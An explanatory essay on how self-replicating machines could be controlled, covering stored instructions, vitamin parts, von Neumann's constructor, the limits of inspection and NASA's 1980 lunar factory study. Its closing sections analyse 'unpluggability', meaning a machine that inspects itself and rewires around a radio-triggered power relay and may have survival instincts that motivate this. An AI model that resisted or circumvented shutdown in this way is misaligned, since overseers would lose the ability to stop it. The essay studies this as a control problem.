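# Controlling Self-Replicating Machines That Act on Stored Instructions

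## Stored instructions and what it means to control a machine that copies itself

A self-replicating machine is one machine, or several working together, that can build a working copy of itself. The mathematician John von Neumann began the theory of such machines in the late 1940s, according to the historical survey *From Idea to Reality*, and engineers have since drawn up plans for using them on the Moon and in molecular manufacturing. They are economically appealing because someone can pay for one machine and have it build the rest. However, a fault in the first machine can be copied too. Whether anyone could correct or stop the machines once there are many of them depends largely on where they get their instructions, as the example of an ordinary machine tool shows.

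A lathe spins a bar of metal against a cutting tool. In a numerically controlled lathe, a small computer moves the tool by following a file, usually generated by design software, in which each line gives a position, a speed or a change of tool. Once the file is in the lathe's memory, the lathe can cut the part without the programmer present. If somebody changes a diameter in the file from 20 millimetres to 25, the lathe makes 25-millimetre parts until somebody changes it back, even if the change was a mistake. The stored instructions of a self-replicating machine are a larger file of the same sort. They are the program for building and operating the machine, which it carries in its own memory and passes on to its copies.

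*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026), a study of self-reproduction in simulated grid worlds, distinguishes building a new machine from passing on the instructions for building it. A constructor that receives its own description will build a second constructor. If nothing copies the description, the second constructor has nothing to work from, and replication stops unless someone supplies a new description from outside. Von Neumann's universal constructor, a machine that builds whatever its description specifies, including itself, avoids this by using the description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as text to copy. Anyone who controls the description can therefore end the copying after one generation by withholding it, or change every later machine by altering it.

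### Three ways to instruct a machine

Under the closest supervision, a person or an AI directs each step. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot built at Columbia University that works this way. It consists of three or five identical modules with magnets at their ends. An operator watches it and sends one command at a time (a step forward, a left turn or a right turn) to steer it into nearby spare modules, which stick to it. When it has picked up as many modules as it started with, the new ones fold into a second robot and break away. If the operator stops sending commands, the robot stops collecting modules. However, the modules' own software stores the timed sequence for breaking away, which the operator starts with a single command.

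In the next arrangement, the machine receives its instructions as it needs them, and nobody has to watch each movement. Some machine tools have too little memory for a long program, so a separate computer feeds them one block at a time. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) find the same pattern inside a living cell. The ribosome, which assembles proteins, stores no plans and works from messenger molecules that come from the nucleus. Blocking the messengers stops production, and Freitas and Merkle cite an experiment that cut the synthesis of one protein by 98% this way. Broadcast control applies the idea as a safety measure. The replicating machines store no plans and act only on instructions sent from outside.

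The remaining arrangement is the lathe's, with the instructions on board. Living cells as a whole belong here, since each carries its own DNA.

Only on-board instructions keep a machine running when the link to the outside fails. A steered machine, or one that receives its program in blocks, finishes the instructions it already has and then waits for more. A machine with the whole program in memory keeps running, but people outside can no longer change what it does. In the summer of 2023, the space probe Voyager 2, which runs on a stored program but does not copy itself, could neither receive commands nor return data. NASA picked up a carrier signal that was too weak to hold any data but showed that the probe was still operating.

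A designer can try to get round this with a fail-safe rule that shuts the machine down when the signal disappears. Freitas and Merkle quote the regulations of a televised robot-fighting contest, which required weapons and motors to cut out within one second of losing the transmitter. That is a good rule for a fighting robot, but self-replicating machines also have to copy the safeguard, even when it is hardware. Each new machine has a cut-out switch only if the instructions specify one and the parent builds it properly.

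An AI can write the instructions in place of a person in any of the three arrangements. Even a plan-only AI, which is allowed to output designs but not to act on the world directly, could write the file that a machine then stores.

### Closure and vitamin parts

Instructions are one of several things a machine needs to copy itself. Engineers use "closure" to mean the degree to which a system can make all its own parts, materials and energy. Freitas and Merkle divide it into matter closure (whether the system can handle and shape everything it is made of), energy closure (whether it can power the work) and information closure (whether it can direct the work by itself). A factory on the Moon that made all its own parts but was controlled from Earth would have matter closure without information closure.

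Most designs cannot make everything they need to copy themselves. Preliminary studies of manufacturing in space, summarised by Freitas and Merkle, estimated that factories that did not have to copy themselves could make 90 to 96% of their own parts and materials. The remaining 4 to 10% are called vitamin parts, which are essential parts or materials that the system cannot make and must be given. The human body is similar in that it can reproduce but must get vitamin C from food. For a machine of ordinary size, the microchip is the obvious vitamin part, because making a few ounces of chips takes many tons of equipment.

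Vitamin parts let people control the machine without a radio link, whatever its stored program contains, because whoever supplies the chips can stop supplying them. Freitas and Merkle describe a biological version, a gut bacterium that engineers altered so that it could no longer make thymidine, a building block of DNA. It lives in the gut, where thymidine is available, and dies within 72 hours outside. The method works only where the missing ingredient is unavailable. The case for a lunar factory rests on not having to ship things to the Moon, so its designers have good reason to raise closure, but each vitamin part they eliminate is one that people can no longer withhold.

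Closure also helps to distinguish the replicators that exist from those that don't. Organisms build themselves from food, or from light, air and minerals. Self-copying programs also exist, including computer worms and the digital organisms that biologists use to study evolution, but they copy only information and depend on computers that somebody else built and powers. Physical machines that copy themselves from supplied parts exist as demonstrations. The Columbia robot is one, but its supplied parts are nearly the whole machine, since each module already contains a battery, motors and a microcontroller. Zhang and colleagues report one success with each of their two body shapes and have not yet tested whether an offspring can itself reproduce.

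No existing machine can build a working copy of itself from raw materials. Ellery (2020), in *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods*, treats such a machine for the Moon as a goal and 3D-printed electric motors as the key step towards it. Some 3D printers can already print most of their own parts by volume, but a person still has to supply the rest and assemble the printer. Claims about controlling a raw-material replicator therefore rest on design studies, calculation and the behaviour of organisms and programs.

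### How fast the numbers grow

If every machine starts copying as soon as it is finished, and none breaks down, the population follows a simple formula:

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

Here N0 is the number of machines at the start, t is the time since then, and T is the doubling time, the time the number takes to double. In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined a microscopic replicator that needs 1,000 seconds to copy itself, an example that Freitas and Merkle reproduce. Ten hours contain 36 such periods, so a single machine would make 36 copies if its copies did not replicate. If every copy also replicated, there would be 2^36 machines, or over 68 billion.

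Drexler's replicator was a thought experiment set in a bottle of chemicals that never ran short. In practice, growth of this kind ends early. Freitas and Merkle note that a population of a similar design in a chemical bath stops growing when the special chemicals are used up. They add elsewhere that machines wear out or suffer damage, or that their owners may divert them to other work. The formula describes only the initial growth, before material, energy or vitamin parts become scarce. How long this growth lasts depends on the supply, and relying on the supply to run out is a poor substitute for control if people want to preserve that supply.

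### What control requires

To change the behavior of a population of these machines, someone has to observe what they are doing, decide what should change, send a command that reaches every machine, and have the machines carry it out before their numbers outgrow the response. A failure at any of these steps is enough to lose control.

Nobody has had to control self-replicating physical machines, so the closest practical experience comes from efforts to eradicate invasive species. *Towards the genetic control of invasive species* gives Bomford and O'Brien's accepted list of requirements. The method must remove animals faster than they reproduce at every population density, no new animals may arrive from outside, and the target must not develop resistance. The analogy is imperfect, because a beetle has no receiver and nobody designed it to accept commands. But the difficulties carry over fairly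 directly, and a machine that no longer responds to the stop command corresponds to a resistant animal.

Surveys of invasive species miss individuals, so a manager who finds none left may declare success too soon. *Invasive species eradication* treats this risk as one of the main dilemmas. If a stop command reaches 99% of self-replicating machines and the other 1% keep copying, the population returns to its old size in fewer than seven doubling times, provided the materials last. For Drexler's replicator, that is under two hours. Any attempt to remove the machines one by one must take out more than half of them in each doubling time to reduce the total.

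The speed of a response matters only relative to the machines' doubling time. A day's delay is harmless if they take a year to double and hopeless if they take 15 minutes. Starting early helps in either case. *Successful Eradication of the Asian Longhorn Beetle, Anoplophora glabripennis, from North-Eastern Italy* cites an analysis of 53 infestations by 18 pest species, in which the chance of eradication fell only from about 50% for infested areas of 0.1 to 1 hectare to about 25% for areas of 100 to 1,000 hectares. But these pests breed far more slowly than Drexler's machine, so it would be rash to estimate the odds for machines from these figures.

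### Limits set before release and commands given afterwards

Some of these demands disappear if the limit is built into the machine from the start. Freitas and Merkle distinguish an embedded veto, a switch inside the replicator that prevents copying under defined circumstances, from an external veto, a signal or other means that someone uses to shut it down later. Their example of an embedded veto is a tobacco plant with two added genes, one that stops seeds from germinating and another that suppresses the first. The plant breeds normally when it pollinates itself. When it crosses with ordinary tobacco, the two genes separate and the resulting seeds do not grow, so nobody has to notice the cross or send a signal.

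A preset limit does nothing about problems its designers did not foresee, and it may stop machines that people would rather keep running. A later command can fit the actual situation, but it has to reach the machines. In 2023, Voyager 2 could have regained contact with Earth through either a stored instruction or a new command. NASA's *Mission Update* (2023) reports that the probe's program already included a routine that would turn its antenna back towards Earth on 15 October. The controllers did not want to wait, so they sent an unusually powerful command from a ground station in Australia. The signal took 18.5 hours to reach the probe, and the controllers learned on 4 August, 37 hours after sending it, that it had worked. The stored routine would probably have restored contact about ten weeks later without any command from Earth.

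### How instructions come to differ from what was intended

A machine that carries out its stored instructions faithfully is only as safe as those instructions, and they can go wrong in three ways.

A copying error is an unintended change that occurs when a machine duplicates its instructions. If offspring inherit the change, it becomes a mutation. *More Recent Developments* describes Tierra, a system from the early 1990s in which the ecologist Tom Ray let small programs copy themselves in a computer's memory and added some noise to the copying. Faster copiers appeared and took over, and so did parasites, programs too short to reproduce unaided that used their neighbours' code instead. Most random changes to a complicated machine would presumably just break it. The dangerous change is one that disables a limit on copying, because machines that have it leave more descendants than those that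 don't. Comparing each new copy of the instructions with the original before using it would catch most copying errors.

Deliberate tampering is a different problem, because someone who alters the file may also alter the reference copy. The usual defence is to make the machine reject any change not authorised with a secret key, but an owner who loses the key can't change the file either.

Neither defence helps against an authorised change that was a mistake, because the key is valid and every copy matches the original. NASA made such a mistake with Voyager 2 on 21 July, when it sent a series of planned commands that inadvertently turned the antenna 2 degrees away from Earth. That small error closed the channel through which the controllers would normally have corrected it. In a self-replicating machine, a similar mistake in the stored instructions would pass to every later copy, and the correction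 would have to reach all of them.

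## Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

Von Neumann set out the plan of his universal constructor in a talk in September 1948, published as *The general and logical theory of automata* (von Neumann, 1951). He imagined a machine floating in a reservoir of loose parts that never run out. The parts come in about a dozen kinds, such as rigid girders, switches that pass signals on, and elements that contract like muscles. The machine catches the parts it needs and joins them together. Von Neumann asked whether such a machine could build others exactly like itself, and he showed that it could if its components had the right organisation. His theory covers little beyond the instructions. The reservoir supplies every part, so in effect they are all vitamin parts. As *From Idea to Reality* points out, the design also leaves out fuel, energy and any means of repair.

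The machine carries a description, which is itself a chain of parts and works like a punched tape. Three components use it:

- The constructor, A, builds whatever machine the description specifies.
- The copier, B, makes a second chain identical to the first.
- The controller, C, runs A and then B, inserts the new chain into the new machine and cuts that machine loose.

If φ(X) stands for the description of a machine X, one cycle of work looks like this:

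(A + B + C) + φ(X) → (A + B + C) + φ(X), and also X + φ(X)

X can be any machine that A is able to build. When X is A + B + C itself, the cycle becomes:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → two copies of (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

A designer can finish A, B and C before writing their description, because they work with any description. This was von Neumann's answer to the apparent circularity of a machine that needs its own description. The designer leaves an empty slot for the chain, then writes φ(A + B + C) and puts it in the slot, which changes nothing about A, B or C. In 1949 von Neumann changed the order of work, so that the copier made two chains at the start and the constructor used one of them up, but the outcome is the same.

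### Two uses of one description

If the constructor had to supply everything in the new machine, including its description, the description would have to cover both the machine and the description inside it. That inner description would have to cover another one inside it, and so on without end. No finite text can contain a complete copy of itself and something else.

Von Neumann avoided the regress by letting φ(A + B + C) describe only the machine, with its slot empty. The constructor interprets this description and builds the machine. The copier fills the slot by duplicating the description mark by mark, without interpreting it.

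A machine could instead examine its own body and describe it as it went. Von Neumann thought this would be harder. A machine's parts connect in all directions, so it is difficult to keep track of which ones have already been examined, whereas a chain has a single path from end to end.

Biologists later found the same double use in living cells. According to Freitas and Merkle, ribosomes correspond roughly to the constructor, the enzymes that duplicate DNA to the copier, and DNA to the description. Von Neumann warned that a gene probably holds only general cues, not a complete description of what it helps to build.

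Von Neumann worked out the plan in detail only for a simulated grid of square cells, each in one of 29 states. A single machine with its tape would have occupied about 200,000 cells, far too many for the computers of the time. Pesavento's *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* describes the first working version, which Pesavento and R. Nobili completed in 1994 after extending von Neumann's rules to simplify the design.

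A much smaller machine on the same plan clearly shows the two uses of the description. Norton (2026), in *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks*, built a constructor out of 143 records, each a tiny logic unit, in a simulated ring of memory banks. In construct mode, it reads its tape and writes the records that the tape describes into the next bank. When it reaches the end mark, it returns to the start of the tape and switches to copy mode, in which it writes the same bits onto the next tape. It then hands control to the machine it has just built. Given its own 3,150-bit description, it rebuilds itself exactly in every generation. Once every bank holds a copy, new copies overwrite old ones.

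### What happens when the description changes

Von Neumann then added another device, D, which can be any machine. If the description covers A + B + C + D, each cycle produces a new constructor, copier and controller with a D attached. If D does useful work, the machine is a factory that also builds copies of itself. D also gives the simplest case of an inherited change. If somebody changes the description of D to specify D′, the offspring has D′ instead of D. It also has a copy of the altered description, so its own offspring have D′ too.

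A toy example makes the sequence easier to follow. Suppose the description has four lines:

1. Build constructor A.
2. Build copier B.
3. Build controller C.
4. Build device D, a lamp with a red bulb.

A finished machine, generation 0, has a red lamp on its side and a four-line description in its slot. Somebody changes "red" to "blue" in line 4. The lamp on generation 0 stays red, because nothing rebuilds it. The constructor then follows the four lines and builds generation 1 with a blue lamp, and the copier duplicates the lines, including the word "blue". Generation 1 goes through the same cycle, so generation 2 also has a blue lamp and a description that specifies one.

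Nobody approved the change, and no step in the cycle required approval. The constructor builds from whatever text is in the slot, and the copier copies it, whether the text is the original, a mistake or sabotage.

Other changes to generation 0 turn out differently:

| Change made to generation 0 | Generation 1 | Generation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Line 4 specifies a blue bulb | Blue lamp, reproduces | Blue lamp, reproduces |
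| Line 1 specifies a constructor with no gripper | Has the description but cannot build | None |
| Line 2 specifies a copier that cannot write | Builds a body but cannot give it a description | A body with an empty slot, which builds nothing |
| Line 3 specifies a controller that never starts A | Has the description but never begins | None |
| Somebody fits a blue bulb by hand and leaves line 4 alone | Red lamp, reproduces | Red lamp, reproduces |

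In the rows for lines 1 to 3, the lineage dies out, so the number of machines stops doubling. Generation 0 still works, however, and with the faulty description in its slot it keeps building sterile machines one after another.

Von Neumann expected most random changes to be lethal, and a software test supports this. Hasegawa and McMullin (2013), in *Analysing the Mutational Pathways of a von Neumann Self-reproducer*, made single changes to a program based on his design and found that the vast majority of the altered versions were infertile.

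*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* defines a replicator's code and machine by which changes its offspring inherit. Offspring inherit a change to the code but not a change to the machine, because the parent builds their machinery afresh from the code. A safeguard such as an off switch therefore lasts only one generation if an engineer adds it to a finished machine without changing the code.

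Even if the description includes the off switch, the switch is vulnerable if it is an add-on like D, because a machine can copy itself without a working switch. An error in the lines that describe the constructor usually disappears, since machines that inherit it cannot reproduce, but machines that inherit an error in the lines for the switch can still pass it on. A designer could make copying depend on the switch, for instance by building it into the controller, so that most damage to the switch would also stop reproduction. But offspring would still inherit a change that removed this dependence.

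In the discussion after his 1948 talk, von Neumann considered whether a separate device could check a machine for errors. He said it is always possible to build a second machine that watches the first and perhaps corrects it, but then nothing checks the second machine, and adding a third or a fourth only shifts the problem. Self-reproduction makes this worse because, if the checking device is part of the machine, the parent builds the device from the same description the device has to check. A reference copy outside the machines would avoid that difficulty, but the machines would need a link to the outside.

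In a letter to the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, von Neumann argued that a self-reproducing machine's surroundings do not hold the information about what it produces. For any object A, he wrote, one can specify a machine that reproduces itself and also produces A in the same fixed medium. The medium is the same whatever A is, so the information about A must be in the machine. This limits how far the machines can be controlled through their surroundings. In the toy example, the same reservoir serves for red lamps and blue ones. Whoever supplies the parts can withhold some of them, but cannot tell from the reservoir which lamp the next machine will have.

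### Predicting what a constructor will build

An obvious precaution is to examine each description before a machine uses it and work out what will happen. Alan Turing, whose universal computer gave von Neumann the idea for the constructor, proved in 1936 that this kind of prediction has a limit. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, with a given input, will eventually stop, and no general procedure does this correctly in every case.

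The usual short proof assumes that such a procedure exists and builds a contrary program around it. This program takes a program's description, uses the procedure to determine whether that program would stop when given its own description, and then does the opposite. When the contrary program is given its own description, it stops if and only if it doesn't stop. This is a contradiction, so the procedure cannot exist.

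Turing's own proof was different, and Sayama connects it with von Neumann's machine in *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem*. Turing considered a machine that has to work out its own behaviour from its own description. Its behaviour consists of working out its behaviour, so the task contains a copy of itself, which contains another, and so on. Sayama replaces "work out the behaviour of" with "build" and gets von Neumann's cycle, in which a machine with its own description builds another such machine, which builds another. On this view, a self-replicating machine resembles someone who carries out a set of instructions to find out what they finally produce. That person never finds out, because each product starts building another.

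The parallel is attractive, but the undecidability comes from Turing and from a 1987 proof by Cohen that Sayama summarises, not from a new theorem about constructors. Cohen showed that no program can correctly identify all self-replicating programs. Given any supposed detector, one can write a program that runs the detector on itself and copies itself only if the detector classifies it as harmless. Sayama contends that self-replication is the source of the undecidability, not just one example of an undecidable property. That is an interpretation, and an inspector would face the same difficulty whether or not it is right.

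The undecidability of the halting problem carries over to constructors. Let D be a general-purpose computer, and let the controller begin copying only when D has finished running some program p. The machine then reproduces if and only if p stops. A test that could tell from any description whether the machine would reproduce would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. This argument assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, but n bits of memory allow 2^n of them, so checking them all is impractical for a control program of any substantial size.

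An inspector can still check a restricted class of designs. If the rules allow only the colour in line 4 of the toy description to vary, and the catalogue has three colours, there are three machines to check. More generally, an inspector can approve only the descriptions that have a proof of good behaviour and refuse the rest. Turing's theorem guarantees that this rule will always refuse some harmless designs.

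Much about the behavior of Norton's constructor can be proved in advance. Norton proves that, for every description that fits on the tape and specifies a machine small enough for a bank, the constructor builds exactly that machine, copies the description exactly and hands over control. The proof also gives the time this takes. For a machine of n records with a description of t bits, the constructor runs through its program 30n + 5 + t times, or 7,445 times when it builds itself. The central step checks 15,872 cases, which cover every relevant state of the constructor combined with every possible reading of the memory cells it is working on. Rocq, a proof-checking program, verified the results.

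However, the guarantee from Norton's theorem ends at the handover and does not cover what the new machine does next. The constructor will build a machine that runs arbitrary programs just as faithfully as it builds a copy of itself, so an inspector who wants assurance about the new machine's behavior has to restrict the descriptions as well. The assurance also applies only to the text the inspector examined, so if line 4 changes afterwards, somebody has to notice and check it again.

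Trial runs are a weaker substitute, because watching a machine for ten generations shows only what it did in those ten. In the example with program p, a machine that has never copied itself may be waiting for p to finish.

### Computing power without replication

*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) proves that a cellular automaton can support a general-purpose computer without allowing self-replicating machines. Cellular automata are the simulated grid worlds in which von Neumann worked out his design. It is easy to assume that universal computation brings self-replication with it, because von Neumann modelled his constructor on Turing's universal computer and because every general-purpose programming language allows a quine, a program that prints its own text.

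Their counterexample is a one-dimensional world, in effect a long tape with heads that move along it, reading and writing. A single head can carry out any computation. But each head leaves an arrow in every cell it passes through, and a head stops at once if it meets another head or enters a cell marked by another, so no information can pass between heads. A head can copy text along its own stretch of tape, but it cannot make another head or use an existing one to continue the work. Cotler and colleagues compare this with a quine, which reproduces a description of the copying mechanism but not the mechanism itself.

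They show that no pattern in this world meets even a minimal condition for self-replication, which requires a bounded pattern to keep changing over time and produce arbitrarily many copies that change in the same way. They also show that any world that can simulate every other grid world of its dimension supports replicators of von Neumann's type, which can perform any computation as well as copy themselves. Any world that supports such replicators can run a general-purpose computer, but some worlds can run one without supporting the replicators, and some support the replicators without being able to simulate every other grid world of their dimension.

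Simpler replicators need no general-purpose computer. Christopher Langton's 86-cell loop, the best-known example, copies itself from a description that circulates inside it, but it cannot run arbitrary programs. So a system may replicate even if it is too simple to compute much, and the ability to compute anything is no evidence that a system can replicate. The theorem offers no method for preventing physical replication, because the rules of the counterexample forbid heads to cooperate and the laws of physics contain no such rule, as bacteria demonstrate.

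### How universal a constructor needs to be

"Universal" also means less for a constructor than for a computer. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, whatever they are made of. But a universal constructor can build only what its parts and methods allow, and it must be made of those same parts itself. For example, an arm that can assemble any frame of girders is universal for girder frames, but it can't build another arm if it can't make a joint that bends.

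Barry McMullin, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, says that what counts as universal depends heavily on context, and that it takes work to ensure that a constructor is among the machines it can build. He says von Neumann avoided this problem by considering only machines that are inactive when the constructor finishes them. McMullin adds that universality is "absurdly overkill" for anyone who only wants a machine to replicate.

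Ewaschuk and Turney (2005), in *Self-Replication and Self-Assembly for Manufacturing*, simulated a far simpler system. Small machines of four types drift in a virtual liquid, and the user joins a few of them into a seed strand. Free machines line up along the strand and bond into a second one, then the two separate. A strand that has not met a free machine for a long time stops replicating and folds into a polygon, and the polygons join into a mesh. The order of the types in the seed determines the shape of the holes in the mesh.

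Ewaschuk and Turney's system has stored instructions, and its strands pass on a changed order just as von Neumann's machine passes on a changed line 4, but a change can do less in their system. An altered description can make a universal constructor build any machine within its range, including a general-purpose computer. An altered seed in Ewaschuk and Turney's liquid can produce a mesh of the wrong shape, or strands that never form a proper mesh, but it can't change the rules that govern each small machine.

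## NASA's 1980 lunar factory and the off switch

In June 1979 a NASA workshop at Woods Hole considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, for satellites that would supply 500 gigawatts of power. According to Freitas and Merkle, the workshop estimated that, starting from 100 tons of machinery, an ordinary factory would need 6,000 years, but a factory that could build more factories would need less than 20.

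The following summer NASA paid for a ten-week study of automation in space at the University of Santa Clara in California. Its leaders informally decided to avoid fully self-replicating systems, which were controversial. In the third week NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, joined the discussions and insisted that the study address such systems. Four participants, Rodger Cliff, Robert Freitas, Richard Laing and Georg von Tiesenhausen, then broke away to form their own team. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the study's final report, includes the team's work as a chapter.

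The team wanted to spare NASA the recurring expense of sending construction workers to the Moon. A lunar factory eventually exhausts the ore around it, wears out or no longer makes what people need, and workers would then have to build a new one unless the factory could build its own successors. Engineers on Earth could also send improved designs for the successors, so the plan assumed from the start that people would be able to change the factory's stored instructions.

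### Two designs

*Feasibility*, the engineering part of the chapter, describes two factories. The first, from von Tiesenhausen and Darbro (1980) at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, builds complete copies of itself. One plant refines lunar soil into bars and sheets, and a second plant turns these into parts. Some of the parts go to a production facility that makes goods for people. The rest go to a "universal constructor", von Neumann's term, which builds the new factory. In one growth plan, each factory builds three others and then stops copying itself, so after three generations there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 factories.

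The lunar factory keeps its instructions in a master control system inside the stationary part of the universal constructor. The master control runs both its own factory and each new one until it has copied the control system into the new factory and handed over command. In the design, someone outside can override the master control at any time.

Freitas and Zachary (1981) also describe the second factory, which grows from a seed of about 100 tons. After the seed lands, five paving robots melt lunar soil into a floor of basalt slabs, and other robots set up the machinery on it under a roof of solar cells. This forms a disc 120 metres across. The factory then makes more machinery of the same kinds and spreads outwards until it reaches a planned size. It can also build new seeds for other sites. Its main computer sits at the hub, partly buried to protect it from radiation, and commands smaller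 computers in each sector. The team estimated that the full description of the seed would take about 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a memory stick.

The team assumed that a 100-ton factory could make 100 tons of its own components in a working year. Without a way to store power, the factory would stand idle through each two-week lunar night, so a working year takes two calendar years. If the first working year goes on setting up and every factory then builds its own copy, the time T needed to reach N factories is:

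T = 1 + log2 N

Growth is faster if all the existing factories work together on the next one, because n factories can then build it in 1/n of a year:

T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N

The first formula gives 512 factories after ten working years, with a doubling time of two calendar years. The second gives about 12,400, with a doubling time of about 17 months. A radio command reaches the Moon in under two seconds, so people could take months to decide what to do and still be in time. Whether machines like these respond to a command matters much more than how quickly it reaches them.

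### Running the factory from Earth

The team chose to study autonomous factories because they were the harder technical problem and because another part of the report already covered remote control. Nothing about the Moon required autonomy, and *Feasibility* also sketches three other arrangements. Workers on Earth could operate the factory directly, with the computer on the Moon only managing their commands. The computer could handle routine work while people supervised it. People could also live in the factory and help it reproduce.

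If workers on Earth operated the factory directly, it would lack information closure, so they could stop the copying by sending no more commands. This would require a link that works all the time and a staff that presumably grows with the number of factories, so a fleet of 12,400 would be difficult for any control room to manage.

After the study, von Tiesenhausen (1982), in *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems*, worked out how the first design might control itself. In a completely known and unchanging environment, a factory could in theory run on a fixed program with no outside input. For less predictable places, he added a second layer of control that responds to events outside the factory with stored programs. An optional third layer would reason about situations nobody had planned for. He wanted this intelligent layer to have no access to the basic layer, which runs the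 power supply and the flow of materials, and only limited access to the second.

In von Tiesenhausen's design, the original factory holds the plan for the whole group. It keeps the supervisory program and gives each copy only the subordinate programs. Preset instructions end the copying, and a factory can then dismantle its copying equipment and use the pieces for production. If a copy's program contains an error, which he calls a mutation, the group's control system reprograms that factory.

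This arrangement is sensible because someone who wants to change the plan has to reach one factory instead of 40, and a copy without the supervisory program cannot start a new group by itself. But a mistake in the original's program, or sabotage of it, would affect all the others. The memo also leaves the questions of where and in what form humans would intervene for further work.

### The diskette demonstration

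The team proposed starting on Earth with a much simpler machine, a robot that assembles another robot from supplied parts. Each robot consists of a computer and one or more mechanical arms. A depot holds the parts as ready-made subassemblies, such as circuit cards and arm joints.

Robot 1 first builds Robot 2's base, computer and motor controls, then its arms, and plugs in Robot 2's power cord. It takes a blank diskette from the depot, inserts it into its own computer, copies its software onto the diskette and removes it. It then switches on Robot 2, inserts the diskette and presses the start button. Robot 2 now works by itself and builds Robot 3 in the same way, which shows that it has inherited Robot 1's ability to copy itself as well as its shape.

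A cable between the two computers would have been easier. The team chose a diskette because it wanted spectators to see that the generations were separate. With a cable, the robots would have looked like one growing system.

In a larger version, Robot 1 builds two robots and each of those builds two more, making seven in all. All seven then start assembling useful products. To repeat the demonstration, the robots take one another apart by following their instructions in reverse, so the team specified bolts rather than glue, welds or rivets.

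The team estimated that the first phase would take about 5 years and cost $5–50 million in 1980 dollars. Manufacturers still built robot arms by hand, and the arms were weak for their weight. The team looked at a commercial arm, the PUMA 500, which had about 500 distinguishable parts and could store roughly 1,000 programmed movements. It concluded that the programming would be extremely challenging but found no fundamental obstacle. Later phases would replace the ready-made parts with metal bars and sheets, and finally with only soil and ore.

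NASA's new leadership did not fund the plan after the change of administration in 1981. The Foresight Institute complained in *Study finds self-replicating nanomachines feasible* that, 23 years after the summer study, there was still no useful self-replicating system. The demonstration is therefore only a proposal with an estimated budget, and it gives no evidence about how such robots behave.

Still, the diskette would carry any change in the program from one robot to the next, just as von Neumann's copier passes on the blue lamp. The cable the team rejected could have carried a correction or a stop command to every robot at once.

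The robots would nevertheless have been easy to stop. They depend on the depot for blank diskettes as well as circuit cards, so the diskettes are vitamin parts too. Each robot also has a power cord, so switching off the electricity to the room would have stopped all seven.

### Switching off a factory

A factory on the Moon would make its own electricity, so the team had to design a way to cut its power from outside. Freitas and Gilbreath record two proposals for limiting the number of factories. The stored instructions could include a counter that ends copying after a set number of generations. Controllers on Earth could also send a signal on a special channel to cut the main power line of one factory, a group or all of them.

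The team expected the power signal to work fairly easily, because a factory generates electricity in one place and distributes it, while a living organism releases energy in every cell. Von Tiesenhausen's arrangement makes this even easier, because a group of factories shares one power system.

The team was less confident about machines of 100 kilograms to 10 tons. It thought people might find it almost physically impossible to keep control of a large population of them. One remedy it considered was building predators, machines that take other machines apart. The team argued that predators whose numbers grew only linearly could control prey that grew exponentially, if destruction was much faster than copying.

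That is true only if the predators start early enough. Suppose that the machines double in number every year, and that 100 predators each dismantle one machine a day, or 36,500 a year between them. The predators would eliminate a population of 10,000 machines in about four months. A population of 100,000 would keep growing, because it adds machines faster than the predators remove them. The team acknowledged that the predators need controlling too, and preferred to build limits into the machines from the start.

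The team also discussed selling "mule" factories, which make goods but lack some software or process needed to copy themselves. It expected a black market in "bootstrap kits" that would supply the missing piece. Withholding software is a weaker safeguard than withholding a microchip, because one copy of the software can complete any number of factories, while each factory needs its own chip.

### Unpluggability

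All these controls work only if the machine leaves them intact, and the team doubted that it would. A machine that can reproduce in an unstructured environment probably needs some ability to reprogram itself, and it might then "program around" any rules its designers gave it. Putting the rules in permanent hardware would not necessarily prevent this, because a machine that is good at building and repairing machines may be able to rewire itself.

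The team thought that hiding the off switch by leaving it out of the machine's stored description would probably fail too, since Laing had shown that a machine could in principle inspect its own body and work from what it found. Copies built from the description would also lack the switch, along with any other safeguard the description omits.

The team called the condition of a machine that people can no longer switch off "unpluggability". It first asked whether a designer can build in a way for an outsider to interrupt the machine that the machine cannot get round by reprogramming or rebuilding itself. The team restated this as whether it is impossible to build a machine that nobody can unplug, but that is a different question. A single machine with a switch it could never defeat would answer the first question, but other machines might still be impossible to switch off.

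The second formulation asks for the least sophisticated machine that could discover a disabling mechanism inside itself and circumvent it. The team held that such a machine would need at least four capabilities, a list it credited to Jerry Gravander, one of the study's coordinators:

- concept formation, the ability to invent new categories
- self-inspection
- automatic programming, the ability to write its own programs
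- reconfiguration, the ability to alter its own equipment, especially if the switch is in hardware

Suppose the off switch is a relay in the main power cable that opens when it receives a certain radio signal. The factory can defeat it only by completing four steps. It must first form the idea of something that shuts factories down, perhaps from records of other factories that stopped after a signal. It must then examine its own wiring to find the relay, write a program to bypass it, since nobody supplied one, and use an arm to fix a wire across the contacts.

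The team thought that a machine lacking any one of the four probably could not work out how to keep itself from being turned off. The team did not know whether having all four would be enough, called that an urgent subject for research, and reached no firm conclusions.

A self-repairing factory needs many of these capabilities for ordinary work, which makes the list less reassuring. It has to inspect itself to find worn parts and alter its equipment to replace them. Cliff's contribution to the study was a plan for a factory that would also design its own products. Automatic programming was a research goal in 1980 and is now routine. Concept formation may be the only one of the four capabilities that designers could leave out of such a factory, and von Tiesenhausen's third layer would include it. He tried to keep the intelligent layer away from basic control, which makes sense as a way to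 separate the capabilities, but the team had already warned that clever software can get around such barriers.

A factory with the four capabilities might be able to bypass its relay but have no reason to. The team suggested, however, that advanced machines may need "primitive survival instincts" to operate by themselves. A designer who gave a factory such instincts would also give it a reason to disable its off switch.

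### The broken receiver

The team analyzed a machine that works out how to resist a stop signal, but a machine with none of the four capabilities can also fail to stop. If the radio receiver in the last example breaks, the signal arrives, but the relay stays closed and the factory keeps running. The same happens if the factory was built without a receiver because of an inherited error in its stored instructions.

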